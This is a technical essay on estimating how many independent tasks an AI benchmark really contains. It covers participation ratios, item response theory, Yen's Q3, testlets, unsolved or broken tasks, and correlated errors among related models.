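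When each system attempts each task only once, the participation ratio can be much too high, even for exact duplicates. Suppose the capture-the-flag suite contains five copies of each of 8 puzzles, each system attempts each copy once, and the systems' chances of solving each puzzle are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two copies of the same puzzle then have a correlation of only 1/3, as in Miller's example, and the participation ratio is 27.7. With more attempts at each copy, it would fall toward 8.

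Evaluators can remove most of this noise with only two runs of every model on every task, using the method of Chun and colleagues. Where the calculation multiplies two results from the same model, they take one from each run. Luck on one run is unrelated to luck on the other, so it cancels out on average. *Through the Looking Glass* splits its data in half for the same reason. Each column of an agent benchmark often contains a single run, so this correction would require new data.

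### How pass/fail results distort correlations

A pass/fail result doesn't show how close the model was to the pass mark. Statisticians often assume that each model has an underlying, continuous level of performance on each task and passes if that level is above the mark. The correlation between two tasks' pass/fail results is then weaker than the correlation between the underlying levels.

Suppose 120 models attempt two tasks, with these results:

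| | Passed task B | Failed task B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed task A | 40 | 20 |
| Failed task A | 20 | 40 |

The pass/fail correlation is 1/3. If the underlying levels follow a normal distribution, they must have a correlation of 0.5 to produce this table. When half of the models pass each task, the relationship is

pass/fail correlation = (2/π) × arcsin(underlying correlation).

Unequal difficulty weakens the correlation further, as with the original and rewritten puzzles, whose correlation could not exceed 0.19. Weaker correlations raise the participation ratio. Sha and Zhao show this with the six benchmark scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. The ratio is 1.66 for the raw scores, but it rises to 2.65 when scores above 0.3 count as passes and the rest as fails, and to 2.96 when the threshold is 0.4.

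#### The tetrachoric correction

The tetrachoric correlation is the underlying correlation that best explains a two-by-two table of passes and fails. In the example above, it is 0.5. For the capture-the-flag suite, if half of the models pass each task, a pass/fail ρ of 0.5 corresponds to a tetrachoric correlation of 0.71, and using the tetrachoric value lowers the participation ratio from 20 to 13.3. The family formula also gives 13.3, but only by coincidence.

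The correction roughly halved the ratios in *BenchScope*, from 7.9 to about 4 for SWE-bench Verified and from 28.9 to about 16 for BigCodeBench. Sha and Zhao report that the correction did not change the order of the benchmarks.

In simulated results for 500 tasks and 100 models, with between 1 and 20 separate abilities, the uncorrected ratio was 1.5 to 8 times the true number of abilities. The error was largest when there were few abilities. The correction removed only 41–51% of the ratio, so a benchmark that tests a single ability could still appear to have several dimensions after the correction.

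Tetrachoric correlations are also unreliable for tasks that few models pass. If only one model passes a hard task and that model also passes an easier one, no model has passed the hard task and failed the easy one. The best-fitting underlying correlation is then 1, even though it is based on only one success on the hard task.

An evaluator should apply this correction only when counting skills. For an average score, ρ has to stay on the pass/fail scale, as with the multilevel models. Replacing 0.5 with 0.71 in the family formula would wrongly lower the effective number from 13.3 to 10.4.

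### Differences between models and the size of the sample

The participation ratio describes how models differ from one another, while a sample size determines how precisely a suite measures one model, so the two numbers can be very different.

Imagine a panel in which half of the models are strong and pass every task with a probability of 75%, and the other half are weak and pass every task with a probability of 25%. The tasks share no templates, codebases or solution steps, and luck decides each result separately. Any two tasks still have a correlation of 0.25, because a model that passes one is more likely to be a strong model and therefore to pass the other. Mazzucato and colleagues give the formula for a set in which every pair has the same correlation r:

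participation ratio = n / (1 + (n − 1)r²),

which can never exceed 1/r². For a correlation of 0.25, that limit is 16.

| Tasks | Participation ratio | Standard error of a strong model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11.6 | 6.8 points |
| 100 | 13.9 | 4.3 points |
| 500 | 15.5 | 1.9 points |
| 5,000 | 15.95 | 0.6 points |

Going from 500 tasks to 5,000 raises the participation ratio by less than 0.5 but makes the score about three times as precise. The correlation of 0.25 between tasks arises only from comparing strong models with weak ones. Each model's ability is the same on every task, so it doesn't make that model's lucky and unlucky results occur together.

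The family formula would go wrong in the same way if an evaluator treated the whole suite as one family and used this 0.25 as ρ. The effective number could then never exceed 4. A correlation across a panel also reflects differences in ability between models, so it does not measure the ρ of one model's results.

The ratio of 16 is not the number of skills in this example either. The models differ only in whether they are strong or weak, and the rest of the variation is luck. If each model attempted each task thousands of times, the luck would average out and the ratio would fall to 1.

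SWE-bench Verified is probably similar. The average size of the correlation between its tasks is 0.27, and 500 tasks all correlated at exactly that level would have a participation ratio of 13.4. The measured value is 7.9, lower partly because some pairs are much more strongly correlated than others. For an agent that solves half of the tasks, the standard error would be 2.2 percentage points if all 500 tasks were independent. Using 7.9 as the sample size would give 17.8 points, which is far too large.

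The participation ratio can also overstate the effective sample size. For 8 unrelated families with a ρ of 0.5, it is 20, while the family formula gives 13.3 independent tasks, so an evaluator who used the ratio would claim too much precision. An evaluator who doesn't know why the tasks correlate can't treat the participation ratio as either an upper or a lower limit on the effective sample size.

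The participation ratio can be too low even as a count of skills when the skills tend to occur together. Suppose 20 tasks need one skill and 20 need another, and results correlate perfectly within each group and at 0.8 between the groups. The participation ratio is then 1.2. *A Note on Using Eigenvalues in Dimensionality Assessment* (Zopluoglu and Davenport, 2017) uses simulations to argue that eigenvalue methods can perform poorly when skills correlate or when single test questions draw on several skills. MMLU-Pro may be an example. Its 14 subjects have an average correlation of 0.95, for which the formula gives a ratio of 1.1, the same value Sha and Zhao measured.

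Sha and Zhao present the ratio as a way to detect redundancy and don't treat a low value as a flaw in a benchmark with a narrow purpose. The ratio may also help predict how far a benchmark can be shortened without changing the ranking of models. The function-calling leaderboard, with a ratio of 1.5, needed 8% of its tasks to nearly reproduce the model ranking from the full set, and BigCodeBench needed 56%. Across eight benchmarks, the correlation between the ratio and the share of tasks needed was 0.64, but with so few benchmarks a correlation that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

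General ability probably accounts for much of the correlation in real suites. *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) compared 51 models on 12 benchmarks of skills that robots need, such as judging distances and pointing to objects. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.487, so the participation ratio is at most about 3.3. Roughly half of the correlation between benchmarks disappeared once the paper accounted for the models' general ability.

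## Counting after general ability is accounted for

In the panel of strong and weak models, results were correlated even between tasks that had nothing in common, because the strong models passed more tasks of every kind. The participation ratio cannot distinguish this correlation from correlation caused by overlap. Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, can do so by estimating each model's general ability and then examining the correlations between tasks that this ability does not explain.

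### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory predicts the chance that a model passes a task. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, places the model's ability θ and the task's difficulty b on one scale:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

A model's chance of solving a task is 50% when its ability equals the task's difficulty, 73% when its ability is one unit higher and 27% when it is one unit lower. Researchers usually set the scale so that the panel's average ability is 0 and its standard deviation is 1.

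The two-parameter model adds the task's discrimination a, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

A model whose ability is one unit above a task's difficulty passes 88% of the time if the task's discrimination is 2, compared with 73% if it is 1. For multiple-choice exams, *Estimating Classification Consistency for Complex Assessments* (Wan, Brennan and Lee, 2007) uses a third parameter for lucky guesses, which keeps the chance of success above a floor. METR's time horizon curve has the same S-shape. There, ability is the logarithm of the model's time horizon and difficulty is the logarithm of the task's length, but the slope varies by model instead of by task.

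Software finds the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best explain the outcome matrix. The software needs every model's result on every task, which many leaderboards don't publish. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that leaderboards should publish these results, because an overall score cannot show whether a benchmark's questions measure one thing or several.

A task gives the most information about a model's ability when its outcome is most uncertain. The standard measure is Fisher information, which for one task is a²P(1 − P), where a is the task's discrimination and P is the model's chance of passing. If the tasks are independent in the sense explained below, their information adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. Forty tasks with a discrimination of 1 and a 50% chance of success have a total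 information of 10, so the standard error is 0.32. If the chance of success were 2%, the total would be 0.78 and the standard error 1.13. Wainer, Bradlow and Wang (2007), in *What's a Testlet and Why Do We Need Them?*, compare this with a high jump, where failing to clear a 20-foot bar reveals very little about how high an athlete can jump.

### Local dependence

Two tasks are locally independent if, among models of equal ability, passing one doesn't change the chance of passing the other. If a whole suite is locally independent, the probability of any pattern of results at a given ability is the product of the probabilities of the individual results. Local dependence is the correlation between task results that remains after accounting for ability and difficulty.

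For the panel of strong and weak models, abilities of 1.1 and −1.1 give the pass rates of 75% and 25% if every task has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. Ability then accounts for all of the correlation between tasks, so there is no local dependence and each extra task counts in full. This correlation makes the tasks useful, since tasks with unrelated results across models would not measure a common ability.

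Local dependence does make extra tasks worth less. The residual is a model's result on a task (1 or 0) minus its predicted chance of passing. The best estimate of ability is the value at which the residuals, each multiplied by its task's discrimination, add up to zero. The error in that estimate is approximately the same weighted sum, calculated at the model's true ability, divided by the total information. The variance of the sum has one term for each task and one for each pair of tasks. Under local independence, the terms for pairs are zero. If every task carries the same information and the residuals have an average correlation of ρ̄ over all pairs, then

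effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ̄).

This is the family formula with the whole suite treated as one family, but ρ̄ is a correlation between residuals, which also changes the answer. Suppose a model has a 90% chance on every task in half of the capture-the-flag families and a 10% chance on every task in the other half, and the results are independent given those chances. The within-family correlation ρ is 0.64, so the family formula gives 11.2 independent tasks. If other models of the same ability have the same chances on these tasks, task difficulty explains the whole pattern. The residuals are then uncorrelated, and all 40 tasks count as independent.

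Both answers are right. The 11.2 applies to claims about the model's success rate on new families, which may be easy or hard, and the 40 applies to claims about its position on the ability scale. To convert ability into a success rate on new puzzles, an evaluator would need to know how difficult those puzzles are.

#### Causes

*Critical Values for Yen's Q3* (Christensen, Makransky and Horton, 2017) describes several ways questions become locally dependent. The answer to one question can determine the answer to another. For example, anyone who can walk several miles can walk one. A test may also ask nearly the same question twice in different words, or groups of questions may draw on a second ability besides the one the test is meant to measure.

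There are signs that AI benchmarks measure a second ability. In *How Many Items Do You Really Need?*, Ramprasath fitted one-ability and two-ability models to six benchmarks, with 42 to 91 language models each. Two common criteria for choosing between statistical models gave different results on all six. The one with the lighter penalty for extra parameters favoured two abilities, while the stricter one favoured the one-ability Rasch model. Panels this small also produce strange estimates. Some tasks had discriminations above 100, meaning that the chance of success jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 at a single level of ability. With a few dozen models, a task can show such a clean split by luck, and its estimated information would then be far too high.

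An evaluator who suspects that tasks depend on several abilities can estimate all of them. BenchMIRT, a tool from the research institute Ai2, estimates several abilities from the results of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions. Estimating more abilities accounts for dependence that spans many tasks, but a separate ability for every family of five tasks would be hard to estimate.

### Testlets

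Exam writers faced this problem before AI evaluators did. Because a reading passage takes time to read, examiners ask several questions about it. Wainer and Kiely (1986), in *CATs, Testlets, and Test Construction*, introduced the word "testlet" for such a bundle of questions. They proposed testlets to give exam writers back some control over computer-based exams that choose each question according to the previous answers. Wainer and colleagues define a testlet as a group of questions that writers may develop as a single unit and intend to administer together, which also describes the task families in a capability suite. They observe that the more questions someone writes about a 250-word passage, the harder it becomes to ask anything new.

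Removing questions that share a passage can change what an exam measures. The US military's entrance test had paragraphs of about 300 words with five questions each. When the military moved to a computer-based version, its scoring method assumed local independence, so the developers kept one question per paragraph and cut the paragraphs to about 120 words. Scores on the new section correlated at 0.38 with scores on the old one, compared with a median of 0.72 for the test's other sections. They were also more closely related to vocabulary than the old scores were. An evaluator who keeps one task per family takes a similar risk if the tasks have to become shorter or simpler to stand alone.

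Wainer and colleagues recommend scoring each testlet as one question, based on a theorem Paul Rosenbaum proved in 1988. Even if the questions within each testlet depend on one another, a single ability can still explain how results are related across testlets. In the capture-the-flag suite, each family would get one score from 0 to 5, and only the 8 families would need to be locally independent of one another.

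The other solution adds the dependence to the model. Bradlow, Wainer and Wang (1998), in *A Bayesian Random Effects Model for Testlets*, gave each combination of test taker and testlet its own adjustment, γ. Without the guessing parameter, the version that DeMars (2006) sets out becomes

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b − γ))).

A positive γ means that this family is harder for this model than its general ability would suggest. γ is random with an average of 0, and its variance measures the strength of the dependence. If the variance is 0, the formula is the ordinary two-parameter model. In simulations by Bradlow and colleagues, the error in the ordinary model's stated precision depended on this variance and on testlet design.

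If γ has a standard deviation of 1, a model's advantage or disadvantage on a particular family varies as much as general ability does across the panel. For tasks with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty equal to the model's ability, the residuals of two tasks in the same family then have a correlation of about 0.17. The 40 capture-the-flag tasks would count as about 24 independent tasks.

### Yen's Q3

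An evaluator can check for local dependence without choosing a model of it. Wendy Yen proposed the most widely used check, Q3, in 1984. Christensen and colleagues give the calculation:

1. Fit an item response model to the outcome matrix.
2. For each model i and task j, calculate the residual d, which is the result minus the predicted chance of passing.
3. For each pair of tasks, calculate the correlation between their residuals across the models.

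The result of step 3 is the pair's Q3. If the two tasks are locally independent, Q3 should be close to 0, though slightly negative on average, because the residuals come from an ability estimate based on the same results. In the Rasch model, each AI model's estimated ability makes its residuals add up to zero across the tasks, so if one residual is high, the others must be a little low on average. For n tasks, the average correlation is therefore about −1/(n − 1), which is −0.026 for 40 tasks and −0.001 for 1,000.

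The residuals add up to zero whether or not the tasks overlap, so the average Q3 stays near −1/(n − 1) even in a suite full of task families. Slightly negative correlations between the other pairs offset the high correlations within families. The same happens in the two-parameter model once each residual is weighted by its task's discrimination. A dependent pair can be detected by a Q3 that is high compared with the others, but the average over all pairs is almost no help in measuring overlap.

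Researchers most often treat a Q3 above 0.2 as a sign of local dependence, though Christensen and colleagues found published studies using cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.7 with little justification. They simulated tests without local dependence, using 10 to 20 questions and 200 to 1,000 people. The largest Q3 that arose by chance grew with the number of questions and shrank with the number of people, so no single cut-off suits every test. They advise comparing the largest Q3 with the average, and simulating data without dependence for each test to see which values arise by chance.

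AI panels are much smaller than these. With 70 models, chance typically moves a correlation by about 0.12 in either direction. Forty unrelated tasks form 780 pairs, and a cut-off of 0.2 would flag roughly 20 to 40 of them.

### Effective test length

Exam statisticians also have a formula that converts a whole test into a number of independent questions. Livingston and Lewis (1993), in *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Composite Scores*, wanted to know how often a person who passed an exam would pass another version of it. This was hard to calculate for exams that mix essays with multiple-choice questions, so they converted each exam into an equivalent one made of simple questions. Their 1995 article, quoted in the software documentation page *ETL*, defines the effective test length as the number of separate pass/fail questions, all locally independent and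 equally difficult, that would give a total score with the same reliability. Reliability, r, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between test takers.

Wan and colleagues give the formula as

effective test length = ((μ − min)(max − μ) − rσ²) / (σ²(1 − r)),

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the scores, and min and max are the lowest and highest possible scores. The bottom of the fraction is the variance due to luck. The top is what that variance would be, on the same scale, if the exam had only one question. Luck shrinks in proportion to the number of independent questions, so the ratio is that number.

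For the panel of strong and weak models on 40 unrelated tasks, the average score is 20. Real differences between the groups, which average 30 and 10, add a variance of 100, and luck adds 7.5. The effective test length is (20 × 20 − 100) / 7.5 = 40, whereas the participation ratio for the same panel was 11.6. If the tasks instead form 8 families with a residual correlation of 0.5 within each family, the variance from luck triples to 22.5 and the effective test length falls to 13.3.

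This only works if the evaluator estimates the reliability properly. The usual formulas compare the variance of the total score with the variances of the separate questions, so they count dependence between questions as real ability. Christensen and colleagues warn that ignoring local dependence makes a test look more reliable than it is. In the example with families, the usual method gives a reliability of 0.94 instead of 0.82, and the effective test length is again 40. When tasks are equally difficult, this method always gives an effective length equal to the actual number of tasks, however much they overlap. Calculating the reliability from the 8 family scores gives the correct 0.82.

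Assuming equal difficulty can also produce odd answers. If every model has a 90% chance of solving each of 20 tasks and a 10% chance of solving each of the other 20, luck affects the scores so little that the 40 tasks have an effective length of 111.

### The Omni-MATH analysis

A forum post from July 2026 applies the formula with ρ̄ to Omni-MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. The post's author calls it a "speedrun sort of project", done at the start of a research fellowship, and says that the write-up is messy and that Claude helped a lot with the derivation. Problems that need experts in biology or cybersecurity are expensive to write, so the author wanted to know how quickly the value of each new one declines.

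The author fitted the two-parameter model to the results of about 70 language models on about 1,000 problems. Ability here means the single quantity that best predicts results on Omni-MATH alone. The author then estimated ρ̄ in four ways. The ceiling in the table is 1/ρ̄, the limit that the effective number approaches as more similar problems are added. The last column applies the formula to 1,000 problems.

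| Method | ρ̄ | Ceiling | 1,000 problems count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, with the wrong correction for bias | 0.0391 | about 26 | 25 |
| Bias measured from the data | 0.0019 | about 518 | 340 |
| Pairs weighted by their information | 0.0013 | about 746 | 430 |
| Slope of the design effect, all problems | 0.0008 | about 1,263 | 560 |

The first attempt corrected Q3's negative bias using the number of models, 70, instead of the number of problems. That mistake explains only part of the drop in the next row. Replacing 1/69 with 1/999 would lower 0.0391 to about 0.026, so the correction measured from the data must have removed something else. The author thinks each estimate came out lower than the last by chance, and that the main lesson is how much the answer depends on the method.

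The last row uses the fact that the design effect, 1 + (n − 1)ρ̄, should rise linearly with slope ρ̄ as problems are added. It did, which surprised the author. But if the author calculated the design effect by summing residual correlations within random sets of problems, a straight line was almost guaranteed, because pairs in a random set have, on average, the same correlation as pairs in the full benchmark, however unevenly the dependence is spread.

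#### How many problems it takes to estimate ρ̄

The author hoped to estimate ρ̄ from 200 problems before anyone paid for the rest. The table gives the average estimate from sets of different sizes, its standard deviation, and the ratio of that standard deviation to the signal.

| Problems | Estimate of ρ̄ | Noise ÷ signal |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0029 ± 0.0030 | about 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.0016 ± 0.0030 | about 2 |
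| 200 | 0.0015 ± 0.0010 | about 0.8 |
| 400 | 0.0010 ± 0.0006 | about 0.5 |
| 800 | 0.0012 ± 0.00025 | about 0.2 |

The ratios mostly match a signal of about 0.0012 rather than the estimate in the same row. With 200 problems, the noise is nearly as large as the quantity the author wanted to measure.

Chance correlations explain most of this noise. With N models, a single correlation varies by about 1/√N, and the average over all pairs of n problems varies by about √(2/N)/n. For 70 models and 200 problems, that is 0.00085, close to the 0.0010 in the table. An evaluator can reduce this variation only by adding problems or models. The author suggests predicting ρ̄ for a new benchmark from its values on many existing ones, but calls it "a big if" whether the values would be similar.

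#### The assumptions

The author doubts several steps in the derivation. The derivation assumes that the correlation between two problems is unrelated to how much information they carry, and that every problem carries the same amount, which the author calls "completely false". The third row of the first table avoids both assumptions by weighting the pairs.

The derivation also uses correlations across different models in place of correlations across repeated runs of one model. The author imagines a model that becomes a different one each time it is used, and assumes that ordinary models behave similarly. But for a fixed set of problems, separate runs of one model are independent, so the correlation describes how models of equal ability differ in their strengths. This correlation may also vary with ability. In a test with clustered questions, Bell, Pattison and Withers (1988), in *Conditional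 independence in a clustered item test*, found that departures from independence tended to increase with ability.

The post's method of estimating ability creates a bigger problem. Its estimates are very close to ones that make the weighted residuals sum to zero, and under that condition the average correlation is the same whether or not the problems overlap. The small values left after the corrections may therefore reflect details of the fitting more than any overlap between problems, so they are weak evidence that Omni-MATH's problems are nearly independent.

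### Strong dependence in small families

Even the true value of ρ̄ can be misleading, because almost all pairs of tasks in a large suite come from different families. Suppose a suite has 1,000 tasks in 200 families of 5, and residuals have a correlation of 0.5 within families and 0 between them. Each task's residuals are correlated with those of only 4 of the other 999 tasks (0.4%), so ρ̄ is 0.5 × 4/999 = 0.0020.

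Even with an average residual correlation this small, the formula with ρ̄ and the family formula both give only 333 independent tasks. The two formulas give different counts if the suite changes size. The table compares this suite with one in which every pair of tasks has a residual correlation of 0.0020.

| Suite | Dependence spread evenly | Dependence only within families of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tasks | 333 | 333 |
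| 2,000 tasks, the new ones in 200 new families | 400 | 667 |
| 40 tasks, in 8 whole families | 37 | 13.3 |

If the dependence is spread evenly across tasks, the effective number of independent tasks cannot exceed 1/ρ̄, or 500. If the dependence comes from families, there is no such limit as long as the makers keep adding new families, because ρ̄ falls as the suite grows. Using ρ̄ from a large benchmark would therefore overstate the number of independent tasks in a small suite with the same family structure. For the capture-the-flag tasks, it would give 37 instead of 13.3.

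The average correlation is even less informative when there are fewer families. Suppose only 50 of the 1,000 tasks belong to families, 10 families of 5, and the correlation within them is 0.9. Then ρ̄ is 0.00018, and the whole suite still counts as about 850 independent tasks. But if those 50 tasks are the suite's only tests of one dangerous skill, a claim about that skill rests on the equivalent of only about 11 independent tasks.

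An evaluator who knows the families can avoid this by averaging Q3 only over pairs of tasks in the same family. Eight families of 5 have 80 such pairs, and with 70 models the chance variation in their average is about 0.013, small enough to detect a correlation of 0.1 easily. Like other correlations, Q3 does not help with tasks that every model in the panel failed.

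## What other models' results can reveal about tasks that no model solves

A model that fails all 40 capture-the-flag tasks provides no information about how those tasks overlap, so an evaluator may turn to the results of other models. The argument for doing so has three steps:

1. If the same models solve two tasks and the same models fail them, the tasks need the same skills.
2. A new model will also tend to pass or fail those tasks together.
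3. The effective number calculated from the panel therefore applies to the new model.

An evaluator who accepts this could run the suite on 100 older models, calculate an effective number of 13.3, and count the new model's 40 failures as 13.3 independent failures.

The last step can fail even if the others hold. The participation ratio describes how models differ from one another, so it isn't a sample size for one model's score. An evaluator could estimate ρ separately for each panel model that passes some of the tasks, but two models with the same pass rate can have ρ values as different as 0.09 and 0.82.

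### Shared results without shared skills

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether questions that models get right or wrong together depend on the same knowledge. Twenty-four models each answered 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, four times, with the options in a different order each time. Apart from general ability, the largest pattern grouped questions by the letter of the correct answer. When reordering shifted a correct answer from B to C, the question moved to the C group.

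Much of this pattern came from one model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" in 81% of its replies and so seemed able to solve the questions whose correct answer was A. When Ali removed it from the panel, the pattern's eigenvalue fell from 49.9 to 35.0, a level that general ability and guessing could explain, although a weaker pattern remained.

In capture-the-flag tasks, a scaffold could have an effect similar to that of answer letters in multiple-choice questions. If half the models in the panel used a scaffold without network access, they would all fail the puzzles that need a network connection. Those puzzles would then seem to need the same skill, even if their solutions had nothing in common.

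Ali's results don't show that shared skills are rare. In simulations, the test detected a second skill as strong as general ability more than 90% of the time, but a skill half as strong only about a fifth of the time.

### Applying the pattern to a new model

Even when two tasks need the same skills in the panel, a new model may have a different combination of skills. Sha and Zhao found evidence of such a change in SWE-bench Verified. The second-largest component of the agents' results accounts for only 7.3% of the variation, but given a random agent from before 2025 and a random later one, it puts them in the right chronological order 97% of the time. Sha and Zhao attribute the difference between the periods to a change in how agents navigate a codebase. Correlations from 2024 agents might therefore describe later agents poorly.

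Other evidence suggests that some of the pattern carries over. Sha and Zhao used the weakest 60% of the agents to choose 100 varied tasks, then ranked the strongest 40% on those tasks. This ranking had a Kendall's τ of 0.81 with the ranking from all the tasks, compared with 0.77 for 100 random tasks. The improvement is small, and it concerns the order of models, which is easier to predict than whether a model will fail two tasks together.

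The panel's count can be too low or too high for a new model. If every model in the panel can both find flaws and exploit them, or can do neither, the count will be too low for a new model that can only find them, because its results on the two kinds of task are separate evidence. If the new model instead refuses all security work, its 40 failures have a single cause, and a panel of models that don't refuse would give a count that is far too high.

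### Tasks that every model fails

The correlation between two tasks is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. If every model fails a task, its standard deviation is 0 and so is its covariance with any other task, which makes the correlation 0/0. The same happens when every model passes.

Researchers usually drop tasks that no model solves. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) studied 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level academic questions. They dropped 85 questions that all 29 models in their main panel got wrong and analyzed the other 428. Adding seven models with less complete results brought back 16 of the 85. Some of the correct answers to those 16 may be lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple-choice, and a single success is little evidence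 of how one question correlates with another.

Unsolved tasks can make up most of a suite. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) has 69 programming tasks in which an agent keeps building on its own code. Of these, 38 were not solved by any model, including 16 of the 20 that ask the agent to build a system and then change it release by release. An effective number calculated from the results would describe at most the other 31 tasks.

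Suppose a panel solves some tasks in 5 of the 8 capture-the-flag families, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, and none in the other 3. An evaluator has to decide what to do with the 15 unsolved tasks before calculating the participation ratio:

| Treatment of the 15 unsolved tasks | Participation ratio |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 12.5 |
| Assume they are unrelated to one another | 24.6 |
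| Assume they are copies of one task | 5.8 |

The results are identical in all three cases, so the differences come entirely from the evaluator's assumption. The unsolved families also matter most to a claim that models lack a capability.

#### More attempts

Some tasks seem unsolved only because each model tried them once. The *Multi-step SWE* evaluation gave each model four attempts per task. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded on 10.1% of its attempts, so with one attempt per task it would have solved about 7 of the 69 tasks on average. With four attempts, it solved 19 at least once.

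Running a model repeatedly doesn't help with tasks that are far beyond it. In *Beyond the Mean* (2026), Llama 3, an early open model, got 906 of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions wrong on every run. Correlations between repeated runs of one model are undefined for such questions, just as correlations across models are undefined for tasks that every model fails.

#### Broken tasks

A task can also go unsolved because it is faulty. Shi and colleagues had people review the hardest tasks from their collection of agent benchmarks, and the reviewers rejected about a third as broken. Four tasks from the GAIA2 benchmark waited for simulated events that never happened, so every attempt ran out of time. A task from SWE-bench Pro required log messages in a format that its instructions didn't specify.

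Failing a broken task is no evidence that a model lacks a skill, so the failure should get no weight. Results from a panel of models can't distinguish broken tasks from very hard ones, because every model fails both. An evaluator has to check that the task can be solved, for example by running a known solution.

### Panels of related models

If some systems in a panel of 16 behave alike, the panel provides less information about tasks than 16 unrelated systems would. Many panels contain closely related models. Shi and colleagues' 16 systems use 8 models from only 3 developers. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) analyses 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. These agents are built on 14 models, of which four are versions of Claude and three of GPT.

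Near-duplicate models make unrelated tasks look alike. If the two scaffolds never changed a model's result in that panel, the participation ratio of 40 unrelated tasks would fall from about 11 to about 6.7. Ali found a real example. When a question counted as correct only if a model got it right in all four option orders, a weak sign of structure beyond general ability remained, but it disappeared when Ali kept only one model from each group of close relatives. The evidence pointed mainly to two pairs, Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B.

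#### How often models make the same errors

Several studies have directly measured how similar models' errors are. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, the Open LLM Leaderboard and HELM. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tests 15 models on legal questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made in forecasting 568 questions.

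Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, ran 38 models five times on each question from ten benchmarks. Their measure is 1 if two models give the same wrong answer whenever either is wrong, and 0 if they share wrong answers only as often as expected by chance.

| Study | Models | What it measured | Result | Comparison |
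|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Open LLM Leaderboard | 349 | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 13% by chance |
| Kim and colleagues, HELM | 71 | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 33% by chance |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 | Same wrong option among failing models | 87% | none given |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | Correlation of forecast errors | 0.77 | 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters |
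| Tieman and Markou | 38 | Shared wrong answers beyond chance | 0.09–0.17 | 0 by chance |

The last row gives a range because Tieman and Markou grouped pairs of models by how similar their writing was on unrelated prompts, measured by how much space a compression program saves when it compresses two models' answers together. The average overlap in errors was 0.17 for the most similar pairs and 0.09 for the least similar. An evaluator could compare models' writing this way to choose a more varied panel, though the link between similar writing and shared errors was only moderate.

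Most of these figures count identical wrong answers, whereas an outcome matrix records only passes and fails. Two models could choose the same wrong option whenever both fail and still fail together no more often than chance. The Colombian law results are more direct evidence of how often models fail together. If fifteen models were each right 80% of the time and failed independently, their majority vote would be right on 99.6% of questions. The actual majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The models' failures therefore overlapped heavily, but not completely, since at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

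For passes and fails, the overlap can be measured by error consistency, which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use as the starting point for their own measure. If two models have accuracies a₁ and a₂, chance alone would make them both right or both wrong on a share

e = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

of the questions. If the observed share is o, error consistency is (o − e)/(1 − e). Two models with 90% accuracy agree on 82% of questions by chance, so if they actually agree on 91%, their error consistency is 0.5.

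#### Why models resemble one another

Kim and colleagues found that, on the Open LLM Leaderboard, two models chose the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and about 8 points more often if they had the same architecture. More accurate models also had more similar errors. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models, using a version of error consistency that also counts different wrong answers as disagreement. They compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, so the trend isn't just a result of companies releasing several versions of one model.

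Models from different developers can also be related in ways that a list of the developers doesn't show. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses statistical tests on models' weights to detect whether one was derived from another. The tests showed that Miqu-70B, from the French company Mistral, was not independent of Meta's Llama 2-70B. Distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs, can make models similar too. In *TokenPrint* (2026), distillation moved a Llama-based model 0.10 closer to its teacher on a measure of output similarity, although the two shared no weights.

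Earlier versions of the tested model may still be useful, because they probably fail for reasons more like its own than other companies' models do. But a panel of only earlier versions would contain little independent information, and it would be least useful where the new version differs from them.

### How the count changes with the panel

The curves that Sha and Zhao fitted to the participation ratio as the panel grew have the form

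ratio with n models = ceiling × n / (n + h),

where h is the number of models at which the ratio reaches half of its ceiling. SWE-bench Verified reached half its ceiling with 7 models, while BigCodeBench needed 35. Cutting BigCodeBench's panel from 153 models to 10 lowered its ratio from 29 to 7.

A ratio near its ceiling doesn't show that a different panel would give the same number. The curve can be rewritten as

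1/ratio = 1/ceiling + (h/ceiling) / n.

If h equals the ceiling, this is Chun and colleagues' correction for a limited number of columns. The fitted ceilings, 35.4 for BigCodeBench and 8.4 for SWE-bench Verified, are close to the values of h, so the curves mostly show chance correlations shrinking as the panel grows. Since the smaller panels were drawn from the full one, the curves don't show what would happen if a new kind of model were added.

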